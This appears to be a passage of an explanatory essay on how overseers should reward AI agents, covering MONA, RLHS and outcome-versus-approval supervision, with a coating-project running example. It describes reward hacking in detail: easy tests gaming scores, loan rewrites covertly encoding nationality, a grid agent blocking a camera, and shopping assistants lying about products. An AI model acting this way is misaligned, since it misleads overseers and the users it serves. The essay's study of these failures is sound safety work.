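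Even with good coverage, a task with ten times as many steps may need a thousand times as many records for the same accuracy under this bound, because the bound includes a power of H. The overseer of fifty coating projects, each with several thousand decisions, doesn't have that many records.

The theorem also assumes that R is the true total reward, so a week-12 mark would not qualify. It assumes too that process supervision gives the true reward for every step, but a chemist can only give an opinion. The theorem therefore compares two kinds of correct information, while an overseer usually has to choose between an outcome that is late or missing and a judgement that may be wrong.

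The result covers learning from existing records, and later work has narrowed it further. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that collect their own data as they learn. It gives an efficient method for many problems, but it also constructs a two-step problem, described by d numbers, in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d if the agent sees only outcomes, and roughly as d² if it sees a reward for each step.

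Long tasks cause a different difficulty, which Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses for factories as well as AI. Suppose each stage of work blurs the difference between good and bad earlier work, leaving a fraction η of the signal. After k stages, the fraction left is ηᵏ. With n finished items and an original signal of strength Δ², the overseer can learn from outcomes about steps up to roughly

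log(nΔ²)/log(1/η)

stages before the end. In Emadi's example of a 50-stage process, with η at 0.85, Δ² at 0.2 and 10,000 items, this is 47 stages, so the process needs at least one intermediate check. With fifty items instead of 10,000, it would be 14 stages. Looking ten stages further back takes about five times as many items.

Emadi notes that coverage worsens exponentially with length in this setting, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply. If every stage blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced checkpoints minimise the data needed for the step that is hardest to evaluate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) estimates that step labels cut the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. Savings of that size are compatible with the theorem and large enough to matter in practice. But all these comparisons assume correct step labels, which the overseer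 of the coating may be unable to provide.

### MONA

A developer with plenty of data may still train an agent to use its early steps to make its later ones look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to prevent this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for all the reward that follows. MONA trains the action at step i to maximise only

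rᵢ + Aᵢ,

where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is approval, a reward based on the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will prove, given before anyone sees its consequences. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training favours only those whose individual steps make sense to the overseer. Approval also stays as given, whereas payments for changes in a mark cancel once the outcome arrives.

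In the main experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote a program. A second model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole task. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the first model at the start that it was a bad programmer.

Suppose thorough tests earn 1 point and the resulting program earns 0.6, while easy tests also earn 1 point and let a poor program earn the full 1. Ordinary training compares the totals, 1.6 and 2, and makes easy tests more likely. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn 1 point, so training doesn't favor the easy ones. In the real runs, ordinary training produced easy tests, all with the same correct output. Its programs scored well on those tests but badly on good tests the researchers kept hidden. MONA's programs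 earned less reward but did better on the hidden tests, although both methods used the same scores.

In a second experiment, the agent rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the agent learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more negatively, which let it infer their nationality when deciding on the loan.

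Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA would probably never have produced AlphaGo's 37th move, because the overseer would not have approved of it. They also acknowledge that it does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that checks for the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. They recommend making each step small enough to evaluate accurately. In January 2025 they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

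How the overseer produces approval turned out to be critical. In another version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval for the rewriting. The agent again learned to hint at nationality, this time through the tone of the text, and the fixed copy responded to the hints. Any overseer who estimates value by running continuations from an unfinished state faces the same risk, because such estimates bring outcomes back into approval, along with any way of manipulating them.

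Farquhar and colleagues rank the possible sources of approval by safety. The safest is an overseer who asks whether the step would help if the overseer took over and finished the job. Asking whether the step would help the agent finish is less restrictive, and they expect this will often be the right choice. The overseer can also pay a research team or a prediction market for a forecast, but the forecast may correctly predict a high reward without showing that the agent will get it by cheating. Approval based on simulated results is riskier still, and approval based on real results turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

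Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) re-examined the third experiment, a small grid world with two boxes in which the agent should push only one into a hole. A camera ends the run when it sees a box fall in, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push in both and score twice. The agent did this in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training and in 0.0% under MONA. These figures come from data the original team released, so they confirm the team's calculations but don't add an independent training run.

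Heath's new experiments replaced perfect approval with approval from simple models that had learned to recognise intended behaviour and cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the job properly in only 11.9% of runs, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, whereas the original runs took about a million steps. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the experiment does not show whether learned approval is safe.

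### Judging after simulated consequences

Other research has found that overseers judge better when they see consequences. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from a simulated customer. When the customer rated the conversation immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's benefit fell. The assistant had learned to promise features that the products lacked, such as an 8K screen. In the alternative setup, the customer gave the rating after a simulator revealed whether the chosen product met their needs.

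Two hundred people then used the two kinds of assistant. Benefit was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
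| Share who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same, so an overseer who collected only those ratings would have missed the problem.

The shopping and loan experiments dealt with different failures, which is why their findings seem to contradict each other. The shopping assistant misled the customer about the future in a single conversation, and seeing the simulated result exposed the lie. Liang and colleagues stress that this result must not depend on what the assistant said about the product. For example, whether the product has an 8K screen doesn't depend on the assistant's claim. In the loan experiment, letting approval depend on simulated results brought the cheating back. Those results were a bad guide because the data rewarded decisions based on nationality, and the agent could influence the results through the text it passed on.

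Hindsight therefore helps when the overseer's forecast is wrong but the measured outcome is right, while MONA helps when the forecast is sound but the agent can exploit the outcome measure. Both problems could occur with the coating. If the agent writes a glowing report about a brittle resin, the overseer should look at weathered panels before giving the reward. But if the agent arranges in week 2 for the laboratory to use a gentle lamp in week 8, rewarding the week-2 decision for the week-8 result encourages the agent to rig the test.

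When both failures are likely, neither remedy is enough. Farquhar and colleagues would keep basing approval on foresight and improve the overseer's ability to spot misleading steps by other means. Nobody has compared that combination against hindsight on the same task.

### Madison Capital

People also disagree about whether financial regulators should judge conduct or results. In February 2026 the SEC penalised Madison Capital, the loan adviser that had kept its pre-pandemic pricing formula in spring 2020, for failing to reassess its prices. Yet all but one of the 143 loans performed or were repaid.

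The good results on those loans do not prove that the firm's prices were reasonable. Suppose that in April 2020 there was an 80% chance of a quick recovery, in which 1% of such loans would fail, and a 20% chance of a long slump, in which 30% would fail. The expected failure rate was then 6.8%. If each failure cost half the loan, a loan with a face value of 100 was worth about 96.6, even before any discount for risk. If the formula still gave 99, the buyer would have paid too much, even though the most likely result was only one or two failures among 143 loans. Because all the loans depended on the same economy, one piece of good luck could account for most of the 142 successes.

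It's also plausible that a proper review would have produced the same prices, in which case the regulator penalized an omission that harmed nobody. The repayment record can't rule this out either. The regulator can defend the rule by arguing that it has to act before it knows which omissions will do harm. But a firm can satisfy such a rule by holding a review that never changes a price.

An overseer who penalises an agent for skipping a step should match the penalty to how much the step changes the mark on average. Suppose a sunlight test lowers the mark by 30 points in one project out of twenty and otherwise changes nothing. Skipping it then raises marks by an average of 1.5 points, which hardly justifies failing the whole project. A larger penalty makes sense if the agent skips the test mainly when it expects the result to lower its mark.

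### Using outcomes to train the overseer

Accountants correct their estimates when outcomes arrive, but MONA does not let outcomes affect the overseer's approval. If an overseer likewise adjusts the agent's reward in year ten to reflect the results from the outdoor panels, the agent has a reason to tamper with them. If the overseer ignores the outcome, a scorer that fails to account for sunlight in the first project will repeat the error in every later one.

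The overseer can instead leave the agent's reward unchanged and use the outcome only to retrain the scorer that gives approval. The agent that designed the coating would then gain nothing by tampering with the panels, because its reward was already final.

This removes most of the incentive but not all of it. Suppose some agents habitually seal the edges of test panels by hand, which makes a coating last longer on the rack but not on a bridge. Their projects look more successful in the records, so a scorer trained on those records will give hand-sealing high scores. The next agents will learn the habit because it earns high scores immediately, even if no agent plans this. Outcomes still reinforce the habit through the scorer, but once per retraining instead of once per attempt. This feedback is slow if outcomes take ten years, but much faster if they take three weeks and the developer retrains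 the scorer every month.

Heath's learned approval comes closest to testing this arrangement, but it used examples already labelled as cheating. An overseer who doesn't recognise hand-sealing as a problem can't label it as cheating.

The scorer should be trained only on outcomes that the agents could not influence, such as those on panels that an outside laboratory painted. Before the new scorer goes into use, a chemist should also be able to explain why a step now deserves more approval. Agents would then still learn only methods the overseer understands, but these could come to include unexpected ones. Experts came to understand AlphaGo's 37th move after the game. Likewise, if a strange coating survives ten summers, chemists can study it and approve of the method next time.

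Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA an action's reward gives the agent no reason to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has a reason to influence the current approval, so it can gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking now. A model may also cheat out of habits it acquired in other training, even if this reward doesn't encourage cheating.

### A decision procedure

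The overseer can choose by answering four questions before the work starts.

1. **When will the outcome arrive?** If it arrives in time to train the agent, the overseer can use it as reward. If it arrives later, it can only improve the scorer or a successor. If it never arrives, only judgements of the work remain.
2. **Can the agent influence the measurement?** This includes influence through earlier steps, such as choosing the tests or the panels. If the overseer can't prevent it, the result should stay out of the agent's reward even if it arrives promptly.
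3. **Can the overseer judge the steps?** Reviewers can try this on old projects without seeing the results. If the steps they approve of lead to success no more often than the others, the overseer needs smaller steps or better reviewers, and should not train on their approval in the meantime.
4. **How much would an unforeseen method be worth, and what would an unforeseen failure cost?** A valuable discovery and a cheap failure favour outcomes. An expensive or hidden failure favours approval.

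Outcomes are the better choice if they arrive in time and the agent can't influence them. Otherwise, the overseer should use reviewers' approval, provided the reviewers pass the test in the third question. If they don't, the overseer should not train on the work at all.

The fourth question can also lead to a compromise. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA in which an action gets credit for rewards over the next few steps, and the overseer's approval accounts for later effects. In the grid world, a longer span made up for poor approval, but when the span was too long, the agent blocked the camera again. The right span depends on how many steps the agent needs to set up a cheat, which the overseer may not know.

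Here is how the answers might look for three tasks.

| | Making a program faster | Designing the coating | Advising on a fuel tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Within minutes | In year ten, or never | Never, if parliament rejects the tax |
| Agent's influence on the measurement | Small, if the overseer keeps the tests hidden | Large, unless a laboratory prepares the panels | Large, if officials see only the agent's report |
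| Judging the steps | Possible but slow | Possible for most steps, weak on sunlight | Possible for data, assumptions and calculations |
| Unforeseen methods | Valuable, and failures are cheap | Valuable, but failures stay hidden for years | Of little use if officials can't explain them |
| Main source of reward | Outcome | Approval | Approval |

The overseer can measure the program's speed on the main workload and reward the agent only if the program also passes hidden tests of correctness. This leaves the agent free to find a method that no programmer would have suggested. If people will have to maintain the code, a maintainer should also review it, because fast code can still be hard to read.

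The coating project needs more than one form of supervision. The overseer rewards each step based on the chemists' approval, has an outside laboratory choose and prepare the panels, and saves the ten-year results for the scorer. Because the chemists are weak at judging the effects of sunlight, their approval of the resin should count for little until a sunlight test exists. If the agent proposes a recipe that none of the chemists understands, the manufacturer can still pay to test it on a few panels without rewarding the agent for the proposal.

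For the fuel tax, economists can check whether the agent used suitable data, stated its assumptions and gave an honest range for its estimates. They should do this before reading its conclusions, since a persuasive summary could affect their judgement. A second economic model that the agent neither built nor chose could show them what would follow if the main assumptions were wrong. This would give them the benefit of hindsight, as in the shopping experiment, but only as far as the second model is right about how drivers respond to prices. If parliament passes the tax after all, the emissions figures can help to train the next reviewers, although they won't learn much from one country's response to one tax.
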